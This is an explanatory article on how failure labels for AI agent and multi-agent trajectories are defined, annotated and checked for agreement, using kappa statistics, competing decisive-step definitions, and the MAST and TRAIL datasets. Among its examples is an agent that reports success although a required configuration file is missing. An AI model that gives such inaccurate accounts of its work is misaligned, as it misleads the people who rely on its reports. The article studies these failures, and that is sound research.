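# Obtaining ground-truth failure labels for AI agent and multi-agent trajectories

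## What a failure label records and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running commands and opening files or web pages, and reads the results to choose its next action. A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents that each have their own role and instructions and send messages to one another. The surrounding software usually logs the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The log of one task is called a trajectory (some papers write "trace"), and each action or message in it is a step. A failure label is an annotation on a trajectory that records something about how the task went wrong. Developers use these labels to debug their systems, and researchers use them to study why agents fail and to score automatic methods for finding the fault.

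An invented example shows what there is to label in a failed run. A company asks a team of three agents for its March travel spending in euros. At step 1, a planner agent passes the request to a file agent. At step 2, the file agent opens the expense sheet, and the tool returns twelve rows, eleven in euros and one in pounds. At step 3, the file agent needlessly opens the same sheet again. At step 4, it adds up the column as if every row were in euros and reports 4,210. At step 5, the planner sends this figure to a checker agent. At step 6, the checker adds up the same numbers, gets the same total and approves it. At step 7, the planner submits 4,210 euros. The right answer is 4,240, so the run fails.

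### What a label can record

| Kind of label | What it records | Label for the travel run |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the run solved the task | Fail |
| Failure mode | Which named kinds of failure occurred | Step repetition; inadequate checking |
| Erroneous span | Which parts of the run contain a harmful error | Steps 4, 6 and 7 |
| Responsible agent | Which agent's mistake caused the failure | File agent, or checker |
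| Decisive step | Which step caused the failure | Step 4, or step 6 |

Failure modes come from a taxonomy, a fixed list with definitions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems. A failure-mode label need not include the location of the problem in the run, and it can be correct without explaining the failure. For example, a label for step repetition would be correct for the file agent's run, even though the repetition did no harm.

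Span labels mark where in a run an error occurred. A span is usually one logged operation, such as a model call or tool call, though some datasets group several operations that serve one local goal. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used grouped spans and marked a span as an error if it introduced, relied on, amplified or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later repaired. One run can therefore have several error spans or none.

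Failure attribution means naming both the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets up the task with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs, each labeled with the agent, the step and a plain-language reason. The agent label is easier to match because one agent usually acts many times in a run, so a method can name the wrong step and still name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes agent accuracy as strictly coarser than step accuracy. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the agent and the step separately in 1,140 long failed trajectories, and the responsible agent need not be the one that produced the decisive step.

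The table gives two answers for the agent and the step because the travel run supports both. The file agent introduced the error at step 4, and at step 6 the checker missed the last good chance to catch it. Published definitions of the decisive step differ on such cases. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points instead of a single step: the decisive error, the point after which the run never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one of its examples, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14.

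### Why a pass/fail check does not supply the other labels

The outcome label is usually the easiest to obtain because a test suite or a reference answer determines it automatically. But many different histories lead to the same result, and Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, call pass or fail "a single bit" for a whole trajectory.

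A successful run can still contain errors. Wang and colleagues annotated 2,790 trajectories of agents doing web research and found at least one error span in 36.9% of the successful ones and 97.3% of the failed ones. So a failure label is a good sign that a trajectory contains an error span, but a success label doesn't reliably rule one out. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a question-answering run in which the agents reached the correct answer but wasted eight search cycles, and one of them confirmed a fact that its own reasoning contradicted.

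A fail label does not show where the error occurred, and the error can be hard to find by reading backwards from the wrong answer. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. The travel run is a milder example, since submitting a number that the checker has approved does not look wrong.

A failed run may not have a single decisive step. Rahman and colleagues report that in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no one turning point. This is compatible with the 97.3% figure, since a run can contain several errors without any one of them deciding the outcome. In long runs, an agent may also make several separate attempts within one session, each with its own decisive error, as *DoVer* (2025) notes about Who&When. If a dataset requires exactly one step per failure, annotators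 will label one in all these cases, even when the run has no single decisive step.

### Three senses of "ground truth"

Papers in this field call the labels they score against "ground truth" or "gold" labels. The words cover three different kinds of warrant.

Some failure labels record that people agreed on an answer. For Who&When, three experts divided the logs among themselves and chose the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each expert flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels as doubtful. They then discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed, and cross-checked each other's work. This shows that informed readers can settle on an answer, but it doesn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. Who&When defines the responsible step as one where substituting a correct action would make the run succeed, but the experts applied that definition by reading the logs and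 using their judgment.

In fault injection, researchers put a known error into a run, so they know its location and type before anyone reads the log. This method scales well. Zhang, Feng and colleagues list Who&When Pro, a synthetic dataset, at 12,326 trajectories, of which people reviewed 100. But the inserted error may not have caused the run to fail, because the agents may have repaired it and then failed for another reason. Even a perfect record of inserted errors doesn't show whether natural failures, the ones agents produce unaided, resemble them.

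Researchers can test a failure label by restoring the run to an earlier step, changing that step and letting the agents continue, which is called counterfactual replay. If the run now succeeds, they have direct evidence that the step mattered. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides runnable environments with its 220 labelled failures to make this possible. Replay gives stronger evidence than a reader's opinion, but only about the particular change tested. Because language models' outputs vary, a re-run may succeed by chance. More than one step may also pass the test. In the travel run, converting the pounds at step 4 would fix the answer, and so would a checker that noticed them at step 6. Replay would confirm both, so researchers would still need a rule about responsibility to choose between them.

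A dataset can combine these three. Researchers may inject a fault and then ask people to confirm it, or have experts propose a step and then test it by replay. Readers of such papers need to know which of the three a given gold label is based on.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The usual check on human labels is to have two or more people label the same items independently and count how often they agree. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Most failure modes are absent from most trajectories, so two annotators who answered "no" nearly every time would almost always agree.

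The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the annotators match. Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most possible beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

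Suppose two annotators each make the same 100 yes/no decisions about whether a failure mode is present. Both say yes on 8 and both say no on 84. They disagree on the other 8, and each annotator says yes on 4 of those.

- Observed agreement is Po = (8 + 84) / 100 = 0.92.
- Each annotator said yes 12 times and no 88 times, so Pe = 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7888.
- κ = (0.92 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1312 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.62.

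So 92% agreement becomes a κ of 0.62. The drop reflects how often the annotators agree on yes answers. Of the 12 items that one annotator marked yes, the other also marked 8 yes, which is two thirds. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that when one category is rare, κ comes close to this proportion, so it measures whether annotators can agree on the rare category.

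The same eight disagreements would give a much higher κ on a balanced question. If both annotators had said yes on 46 items and no on 46, Po would still be 0.92, but Pe would fall to 0.5 and κ would rise to 0.84. *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005), an introduction to κ for medical readers, lists this dependence on how common the finding is as a limitation of κ. κ values from datasets with very different failure rates are therefore not strictly comparable. Reporting only the percentage would be worse, though, because a small difference in accuracy can accompany a large difference in κ. When Cemri and colleagues compared a language-model annotator with their human experts, accuracy was 94% and κ was 0.77. With an earlier version of the prompt, which had no worked examples, accuracy was 89% and κ was only 0.58.

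How high κ should be is a matter of convention. On one scale common in medicine, 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". A stricter convention from content analysis, which Artstein and Poesio report as the usual one in computational linguistics, requires more than 0.8 but allows tentative conclusions from 0.67. The 0.62 in the example is substantial on the medical scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under the stricter convention.

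With three or more annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' κ. The formula is the same, but the observed agreement, Po, is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three annotators say yes and one says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Fleiss' κ computes Pe from all annotators' pooled answers, while Cohen's κ uses each annotator's own rates, but this usually makes little difference.

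### Agreement on a step number

κ suits a fixed set of categories that mean the same thing for every item, such as the 14 failure modes of MAST. Step numbers are a poor fit. Step 7 of one run has nothing in common with step 7 of another beyond its number. When the labels spread over many numbers, chance matches are rare, Pe is close to zero and κ is little more than the raw percentage. Rahman and colleagues report a κ of 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step it is. The second value probably has much less chance agreement taken out of it than the first, so their closeness does not show that the two questions were equally hard.

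κ also counts every disagreement the same. Take a 50-step run in which one annotator picks step 20 and the other step 21, and treat each step as a yes/no decision. They agree on 48 of the 50 steps, or 96%. Expected agreement is 0.9608, so κ is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for two people who may have had the same event in mind. Artstein and Poesio describe a similar problem with dividing a text into topics, where annotators tend to agree on the bulk of each segment and differ over its exact edge. One remedy they discuss is Krippendorff's α, a related coefficient that can charge less for near misses than for distant ones. The price is that someone has to choose how much less, and the value of α changes with that choice.

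Most work on failure attribution therefore reports simpler scores. Exact-match agreement is the share of trajectories on which two labels point to the same step. Within-k agreement also counts trajectories on which the labels are up to k steps apart. Researchers use both to compare annotators with one another and to compare a method's predictions with the gold labels.

In LongRCA Bench, across 310 pairs of independent human labels, annotators named the same responsible agent 66.1% of the time and exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raised step agreement only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators were evidently blaming different events in many of these runs, since the five-step allowance would have removed most disagreements if they had only been about where an error began.

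How lenient a tolerance window is depends on the length of the run. In a ten-step trajectory, the median length in Who&When, a guess of step 5 is within five steps of every possible answer. In LongRCA Bench, where the median is 145 steps, the same window covers about 8% of the run. Exact match does not correct for chance or habit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that where the gold step usually falls at the end of the run, guessing by position alone can earn a high score.

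### Reliability and validity

These statistics all measure reliability, which is whether other people, or the same people on another day, would produce the same labels. Validity is whether the labels are correct. Low reliability is a warning about validity, because when two annotators name different steps, either one of them is wrong or the instructions allow more than one answer. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with witnesses, who may share a prejudice and agree on something false.

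Reliability figures also depend on annotators having worked independently. Agreement reached through discussion is little evidence that a new group would choose the same labels, so the useful figure for a consensus dataset is the agreement measured before discussion. Chen and colleagues report an α of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step in the first independent round, before experts jointly settled the uncertain cases.

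Checking validity requires evidence from outside the annotators' reading, such as execution. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used execution to locate the decisive step in 47 trajectories of coding agents. That step was an edit to the code in 6% of cases and a read, such as opening a file, in 81%. Judges chose an edit 31% of the time. A wrong idea becomes visible in an edit, so annotators who all look there could agree closely while missing the step at which the agent formed the idea. The execution labels were not fully stable either. When the researchers repeated the test on ten of the trajectories with a larger budget for re-runs, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six.

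## Competing definitions of the step that caused a failure

A hypothetical 12-step run shows where the published definitions of the decisive step disagree. In it, a company asks a team of agents to pay a supplier's 1,250-euro invoice and report the amount paid.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The planner assigns the task, and the reader agent opens the invoice |
| 3 | The reader misreads the total as 1,520 |
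| 4 | The planner sends the figure to a checker, whose job is to compare it with the invoice |
| 5 | The checker approves 1,520 |
| 6–8 | The planner orders the payment, and the payments agent prepares the transfer |
| 9 | The payments agent sends 1,520 euros, which the bank cannot recall |
| 10–11 | The bank confirms, and the payments agent files the confirmation |
| 12 | The planner reports that the invoice is paid, at 1,520 euros |

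### Four definitions

Several later papers reuse the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues wrote for Who&When. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ with a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the new run τ(t). The mistake is a decisive error if the new run succeeds, and the label goes to the earliest decisive error:

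t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

In the payment run, correcting the reading at step 3 would have led to a correct payment. Correcting the approval at step 5 or the transfer at step 9 would also have done so, but the label is step 3 because it comes first. Step 12 does not qualify, because changing the report would not reverse the transfer.

Chen and colleagues, whose dataset is called TraceElephant, ask when success stopped being possible. In the same notation, with τ≤t for the run up to and including step t:

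t* = min { t : Z(τ≤t followed by c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c }

Until step 8, an agent could still have reopened the invoice and corrected the transfer. After step 9 no continuation succeeds, so the formula gives step 9. However, Chen and colleagues also have a rule for runs in which a later agent has the job of catching the mistake. They treat such a run as recoverable until that agent misses the mistake, and they label the step where it does. This rule gives step 5. The formula and the rule agree only when no agent after the checker could have caught the error, and here both the planner and the payments agent could have.

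*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels the critical failure, defined as the first unrecoverable failure by any agent. Its annotation procedure describes this slightly differently, as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent "does not recover". The two definitions pick different steps in the payment run, because the agents never recovered from the misreading at step 3 but could have done so until step 9. The published examples mostly seem to follow the second definition, which gives step 3.

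For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues label the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error, if that error is relevant to the failure and remains unrepaired at the end. Under a written rule, the label stays on that step even if a verifier later misses the error. This definition again selects step 3, and the rule explicitly excludes step 5.

| Definition | Step in the payment run | Agent at that step |
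|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 3 | Reader |
| TraceElephant, formula | 9 | Payments agent |
| TraceElephant, rule about roles | 5 | Checker |
| AgentRx, "does not recover" | 3 | Reader |
| AgentRx, "unrecoverable" taken strictly | 9 | Payments agent |
| LongRCA Bench | 3 | Reader |

Each of these definitions selects the earliest step of a different kind, such as a mistake worth correcting, a point of no return or an error that nobody repaired. A method that names step 3 could therefore be right on one dataset and wrong on another, even if the log and the interpretation of it are the same.

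### Who continues the corrected run

The Who&When definition does not specify who continues the run after the correction, but its wording suggests that whoever does makes no further mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition that way, with the rest of the run allowed to "unfold correctly".

The test is very easy to pass if every step after the corrected one is assumed to go right. Suppose the planner had named the wrong folder at step 1 of the payment run and corrected itself at step 2. Nobody would blame the failure on that slip. But if we correct step 1 and let everything afterwards go right, the run succeeds, so the slip meets the formula and, being the earliest, gets the label. Read literally, the formula selects the first mistake of any kind that the agents made while success was still possible. It doesn't account for severity, which the human annotators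 had to judge. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that where several agents made mistakes, people had to select the most severe ones, and that severity can be subtle and even subjective.

Who&When and AgentRx label different steps as the failure in the same run, in which agents had to compare documents. Who&When puts the failure at step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not reliably reach the documents. AgentRx puts it at step 33, arguing that the coordinating agent recovered from the access problem by switching to a file-reading agent, which then tried to open a downloaded paper at a path that did not exist. Each label is defensible under its paper's own definition, Who&When's because a better action at step 3, followed by flawless work, would have produced a success, and AgentRx's because the agents got past the problem at step 3 without that better action.

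Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and another benchmark. The annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, 61.9% of the errors were later repaired by the agents and 31.4% persisted to the end. A rule that excludes repaired errors therefore rules out many candidates but can still leave several.

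*ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to rank steps by how likely they are to be the root cause, instead has the original agents continue from the corrected step, and calls the error decisive if that run succeeds. The label then depends on how good the agents are. If the payments agent often mistypes amounts, a re-run from a corrected step 3 may fail anyway, and the misreading would not count as decisive on that attempt. If the team were much stronger, its planner might reopen the invoice at step 6 even without the correction at step 3, so a success after the correction would be weak evidence that the misreading caused the original failure.

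Chen and colleagues ran into the first of these problems when they built a method that tests candidate steps by re-running them. They follow the corrected run for only three steps because, they argue, many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not make a long run succeed. Their method therefore tests whether the agents behave better just after the correction, but not whether the task would have succeeded, which the Who&When formula requires.

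An ideal continuation shows whether a competent team could still have succeeded from that point, which suits a judgment about which action was wrong. For a developer deciding what to fix, the actual continuation is more useful because it shows whether this team would have succeeded. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) goes further towards the ideal, with a prompt that tells a language model to place every label at the first departure from what an ideal agent would have done. This standard can move the label to a step that contains no clear mistake, since an ideal agent might have looked for a credit note before reading the invoice.

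### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose that the payments agent also looked up the wrong bank account at step 7. Either error is enough to make the run fail, which philosophers call overdetermination. If we correct one error and change only what follows from that correction, the run still fails because of the other error. Neither error then passes the Who&When test, and the run has no decisive error. If we instead assume a flawless continuation, correcting step 3 also fixes the error at step 7, so step 3 gets the label. LongRCA Bench also labels step 3. Both labels omit the account error, so a developer who repaired only the labelled step would still have a system that sends money to the wrong account. Automatic methods also struggle with multiple errors. *AgentEval* (2026), which traces errors back through a graph of dependent steps, reports that 41% of its wrong attributions involved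 independent upstream failures meeting at one step.

When a failure comes from an omission, there is no wrong action to replace. If the task also required an entry in the company's ledger and no agent made one, TraceElephant's formula puts the label on step 12, because an agent could still have made the entry until then. In LongRCA Bench, the annotators attached omissions to something an agent had written. In one coding run, they chose an instruction at step 27 that asked for a new parser but not for connecting it to the function that needed it. In another, they chose step 133, where an agent reported success although a required configuration file was missing. Both choices are reasonable, but they place the same kind of error at different stages, first when an agent planned the work and then when an agent declared it finished.

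The instruction at step 27 is also an example of an error passed from one agent to another. LongRCA labels the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out. The recipient's step qualifies only if it departs from the instruction or adds a new error. LongRCA also allows the task input to be labeled if the task and the official test explicitly contradict each other. TraceElephant's rule about roles can give a different label, because an agent that has a duty to check the instruction is labeled if it fails to do so. The two rules assign responsibility differently, so more evidence about what happened in the run would not settle which label is right.

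In one AgentRx run, the coordinating agent asked the web-browsing agent to take a snapshot from a YouTube video, which that agent had no means of doing. The annotators recorded the same failure at steps 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25, chose step 5 as the root cause and named the web-browsing agent as the failing agent. The LongRCA rule would probably put the label on the coordinator's request instead. The choice of step 5 is also hard to reconcile with "unrecoverable", because the coordinator could have tried another approach after any of the first five refusals, and failure became certain only when the agents stopped trying. *DeFA* (2026), a method in which a language model picks the decisive error, adds a condition that helps with such cases, which is that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that point. The web-browsing agent seems to have had no such alternative at step 5.

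The definitions work worst when a run goes wrong gradually. For example, a coding agent might make twenty slightly poor choices, each of which lowers its chance of success a little. Correcting any one of them will rarely change the result if the same agent continues from there. If a flawless agent takes over instead, correcting any of them will change the result, so the label goes to the first poor choice, however small. Definitions also differ on errors that the agents repair but that use up much of the run. Qi and colleagues keep a repaired error as a candidate if the repair took more than half of the run, since the agents may then have had too few steps left to finish. LongRCA Bench excludes repaired errors no matter how many steps the repair took.

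### Taking the earliest step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduce the rule "take the earliest" for runs that contain several decisive errors. *ReCast* states that its root cause is unique "by definition", meaning that the rule itself makes it unique.

The earliest-error rule steers annotators away from the final wrong answer and other symptoms, and it gives them a way to choose when two candidates seem equally serious. Correcting an early error also often removes the later ones that followed from it. But an early error isn't necessarily an important one. Qi and colleagues define the critical error as the earliest decisive one, yet they call a simple earliest-candidate rule insufficient when they build their method. In their example, an early mistake wastes steps and a separate, later mistake produces the wrong result. They would choose the early one only if the lost steps plausibly prevented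 the agents from avoiding the later one. *DeFA* also abandons the rule and compares how directly each candidate explains the failure.

Which step is earliest can also depend on how finely the software logs a run. In a travel-planning run of 223 steps from LongRCA Bench, an agent treated nightly prices as totals for two nights. It made this mistake for five properties in a single output, which the log divides into steps 73 to 77. The gold label is step 73, but the agents eventually booked the property at step 74. The label makes sense as the start of a five-step event, but it would fail a strict test of that one step, because correcting step 73 alone would not have changed the booking.

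The same case shows that a labelled error may not have caused the recorded failure. With the nightly price counted twice, flights and lodging come to 1,230 dollars, which is over the 1,200-dollar budget. However, the benchmark's evaluator failed the itinerary on common-sense checks and never ran the budget test. The annotators found a real and lasting error, as LongRCA's definition requires, but the record does not show that fixing it would have made the itinerary pass.

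### Several steps, an interval or a distribution

In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reject the assumption that each failure has one correct step. Their label is a set of pairs, each consisting of a step and the reason for choosing it:

F(τ) = { (t₁, r₁), …, (tₖ, rₖ) }

Three experts independently mark every step they think contributed to the failure, and the dataset ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. If all three marked step 3 of the payment run, two marked step 5 and one marked step 9, the shares would be 100%, 67% and 33%. Experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, according to In and colleagues, who argue that many disagreements reflect different ideas of a correct strategy. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

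This format keeps information that a single label would lose, including the account error at step 7. But the shares measure expert opinion, and a step that only one expert noticed may have mattered most. Accepting more steps as correct also makes it easier for a method to score well, so scores on this dataset are not comparable with scores on Who&When.

Labeling an interval instead of a single step is a compromise. *Failure as a Process* defines the "fix window" as the interval between the decisive error and the point after which the run never recovers. Half of its 1,184 failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7 and the later point by about step 12. The paper uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody observed a recovery. In the payment run, the window opens at step 3, but its end is debatable because no agent tried to correct the figure. One reader might end the window immediately,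 and another might end it at the transfer in step 9.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* spreads responsibility over the whole run. It defines V(hₜ) as the probability that this particular agent succeeds if it continues from the history up to step t with its remaining budget of steps. The responsibility share of a step is the fall in that probability, divided by the probability at the start:

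share of step t = ( V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) ) / V(h₀)

On a failed run the shares add up to one, and a negative share marks a partial recovery. The decisive step is the one with the largest fall. If that fall is at least half of the total loss, the failure is a "cliff". Otherwise it is "erosion", a gradual decline. The definition also makes TraceElephant's point of no return testable. Nobody can try every continuation, so the paper looks for the earliest step from which the chance of success is, with 95% confidence, below 15% and stays there.

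Suppose the team in the payment run, treated as one agent, starts with a 0.8 chance of success. The misreading at step 3 lowers it only to 0.6, because the checker usually catches such errors. The approval at step 5 lowers it to 0.1, and the transfer at step 9 lowers it to zero. Their shares of the responsibility are 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, so the checker's approval is the decisive step. Now suppose instead that the checker approves everything. The chance of success might start at 0.7 and fall to 0.1 at step 3, and the approval would not change it. The misreading would then have 86% of the responsibility, although the log is identical.

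This dependence on the agent's usual behaviour suits a controller that must decide when to restart a run, but is less suitable for assigning fault. If the reader misread every invoice of this kind and the checker approved every figure, the chance of success would be close to zero before step 1. The method would then identify no failure step, though anyone reading the log would point to step 3.

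## Expert labels for kinds of failure: MAST and TRAIL

Annotators who label only the kind of failure can record that the checker's verification in the payment run was faulty without deciding whether the checker or the reader is to blame. But they need a list of kinds of failure, and they must all understand its entries the same way. MAST and TRAIL are two such lists, each published with labelled trajectories. MAST labels apply to whole runs of multi-agent systems, while TRAIL labels apply to single spans.

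### How six experts built MAST

For Cemri and colleagues' study, six experts read 150 trajectories using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. In the first stage, open coding, a reader attaches a short description to each passage where something seems to go wrong. For the payment run, these might be "misread the total" and "approved a wrong figure". The reader then compares each new passage with earlier ones, merges descriptions that mean the same thing and splits those that cover two different things. The readers stop at "saturation", when further trajectories no longer add new categories.

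This method suits a subject that nobody has categorized yet, but the experts could only find kinds of failure that occurred in the systems they studied and were visible in the logs.

Three annotators then tested the draft list. They independently labelled five trajectories, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and moved on to five new trajectories. After three rounds and 15 trajectories, κ averaged 0.88. The published taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

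| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset; failure to ask for clarification; task derailment; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action |
| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

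An annotator answers yes or no to each mode for the whole trajectory, so a run can have several modes or none. Some modes are easy to label, such as step repetition by the file agent in the travel run. The checker in that run is harder. It added up the column but never looked at the currencies, which is incomplete verification, and it approved a wrong total, which is incorrect verification. Two careful readers could choose different modes unless they had agreed on a rule, which the annotators could do in their discussions between rounds.

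### What the agreement figures show

A κ of 0.88 is above 0.8, the stricter threshold used in content analysis. Three people who had discussed the definitions at length could apply them in nearly the same way. This is good agreement for categories as loose as "task derailment", but it is based on a small number of decisions.

Suppose two annotators label five trajectories for 14 failure modes. Each makes 70 yes/no decisions and says yes in 14 of them. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If they disagree on two decisions, κ is 0.91. If they disagree on four, it is 0.82. A couple of borderline cases in one round can therefore lower κ from excellent to good.

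The sample is also too small to test each mode. A mode that occurs in one trajectory in twenty has a 46% chance of not occurring in any of the 15. The annotators would then agree that it was absent every time, without showing that they could recognise it. The stopping rule probably also raised the agreement figure slightly, because the annotators kept revising until agreement was high and could have stopped after a round in which it was high by chance.

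A bigger limitation is that the annotators helped write the codebook. When two of them agreed on a borderline case, they may have been remembering an earlier discussion rather than relying on the written definition. The agreement score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that an engineer who had only the definitions would choose the same labels.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, ran a test closer to that situation for their own taxonomy of 65 failure types. A second annotator practised on a separate set of cases, then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement on the type of failure (κ) was 0.65 for the GitHub cases and 0.72 for the research papers, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot before they refined the codebook. These figures are not strictly comparable with MAST's, because this annotator chose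 one type out of 65 while MAST's annotators answered 14 yes/no questions. But they suggest that agreement can be considerably lower when the second annotator did not help develop the codebook.

Cemri and colleagues later ran another round on systems they had not used to build the list, and κ was 0.79. In the 70-decision example, only two more disagreements would lower κ from 0.88 to 0.79, so the drop is weak evidence that the definitions work less well on new systems. The result is fairly encouraging about new systems, but the round apparently did not involve new annotators.

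The 0.79 may also be the only human agreement figure for the final version of MAST. The released human labels come from four rounds, which used lists of 18, 17, 17 and 14 modes. If the fourth round was the one on unseen systems, as the order suggests, the annotators reached 0.88 with longer lists than the published one.

### Human and model labels in the MAST release

Cemri and colleagues released two sets of labels for MAST. One covers 21 trajectories according to the paper, or 19 in the current file, each labelled by three people. The other covers 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems, all labelled by a language model. The reported κ of 0.88 measures agreement among the human annotators. For the larger set, the relevant figure is the κ of 0.77 between the model and the experts. Describing MAST as a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated trajectories with a κ of 0.88 could easily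 lead readers to think that experts had annotated them.

Cemri and colleagues warn that human labels from different rounds are not comparable, because the list of failure modes changed between rounds. If the first three rounds had five trajectories each, only four to six trajectories have human labels for the 14 published modes, which is far too few to score an automatic method. Researchers who use the 1,642 model-labeled trajectories instead are measuring agreement with another model, and their counts of each mode also depend on that model's judgment.

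### TRAIL and its labels for single spans

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people label a much larger set in more detail. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging examined every model call and tool call in 148 trajectories, in order. They recorded 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trajectory. For each error, they gave the span where it occurred, its category, the passage that served as evidence, a short description and an impact of low, medium or high. They also rated each trajectory from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and planning.

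In one labelled span, an agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. The annotator quoted the code and labelled the span as a tool selection error with high impact. Because the label includes a location and a quotation, a reader can check it against the log in a minute or two. A "yes" for task derailment in MAST takes much longer to check because it applies to the whole trajectory.

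The taxonomy covers more than the agents' own reasoning and coordination:

| Area | Examples of categories |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text-only and tool-related hallucinations; poor information retrieval; misinterpretation of tool output; tool selection errors; formatting errors; instruction non-compliance |
| System execution | Incorrect tool definitions; rate limits; authentication errors; timeouts |
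| Planning and coordination | Context handling failures; resource abuse, such as needlessly repeated calls; goal deviation; task orchestration errors |

In about 118 of the trajectories, a manager agent and a search agent work on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires web research. In the other 31 or so, a single coding agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. The published figures for the two groups sum to 149 trajectories and 835 errors, while the published totals are 148 and 841, but the difference is too small to matter here.

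Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on the length of its output, to bring out errors. The agent still made the mistakes itself, so these are natural failures in the sense used here. But their frequencies partly reflect the added constraints, so ordinary coding agents may fail in different proportions. Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance account for 353 of the 841 errors (42%), and about 44% of those 353 had low impact.

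The annotators also judged each run only by its log, without checking facts on the web or elsewhere, so they could miss a false statement that nothing in the log contradicted. Deshpande and colleagues further acknowledge that the dataset covers only text and that many categories have very few examples. The labels do not identify a decisive step. The impact rating records how serious an annotator thought an error was, but when a run has three high-impact errors, no label shows which one made the task fail.

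### What TRAIL's revision rate measures

Deshpande and colleagues report "high inter-annotator agreement", based on reviewers who went over existing labels and changed those they thought were wrong. The reviewers changed 5.63% of the spans in 30 coding trajectories and 5.31% in 33 GAIA trajectories. These figures are not a κ, and they do not come from people labelling the same trajectories independently.

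These percentages use all reviewed spans as the denominator, but only 575 of the 1,987 spans in TRAIL contain an error. When a reviewer leaves an unlabelled span unchanged, that counts as agreement, just as two annotators who both answer "no" to a rare failure mode agree without showing that they could recognise it. It would be more useful to know how often the reviewers changed a span that had an error label. Deshpande and colleagues do not report this rate, but their figures allow an estimate of how high it could be.

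The estimate assumes that every change was made to a span that already had an error label. It also requires guessing how many such spans the reviewers saw. One guess is that error spans made up the same share of the reviewed spans as of the full dataset. Another is that each reviewed trajectory had the average number of error spans for its part of the dataset.

| | GAIA | SWE-bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
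| Spans reviewed | 697 | 444 | 1,141 |
| Spans changed | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| Error spans in the full dataset | 383 of 977 | 192 of 1,010 | 575 of 1,987 |
| Highest revision rate, same share of error spans | 13.5% | 29.6% | 17% |
| Highest revision rate, same number per trajectory | 34.5% | 13.5% | 21% |

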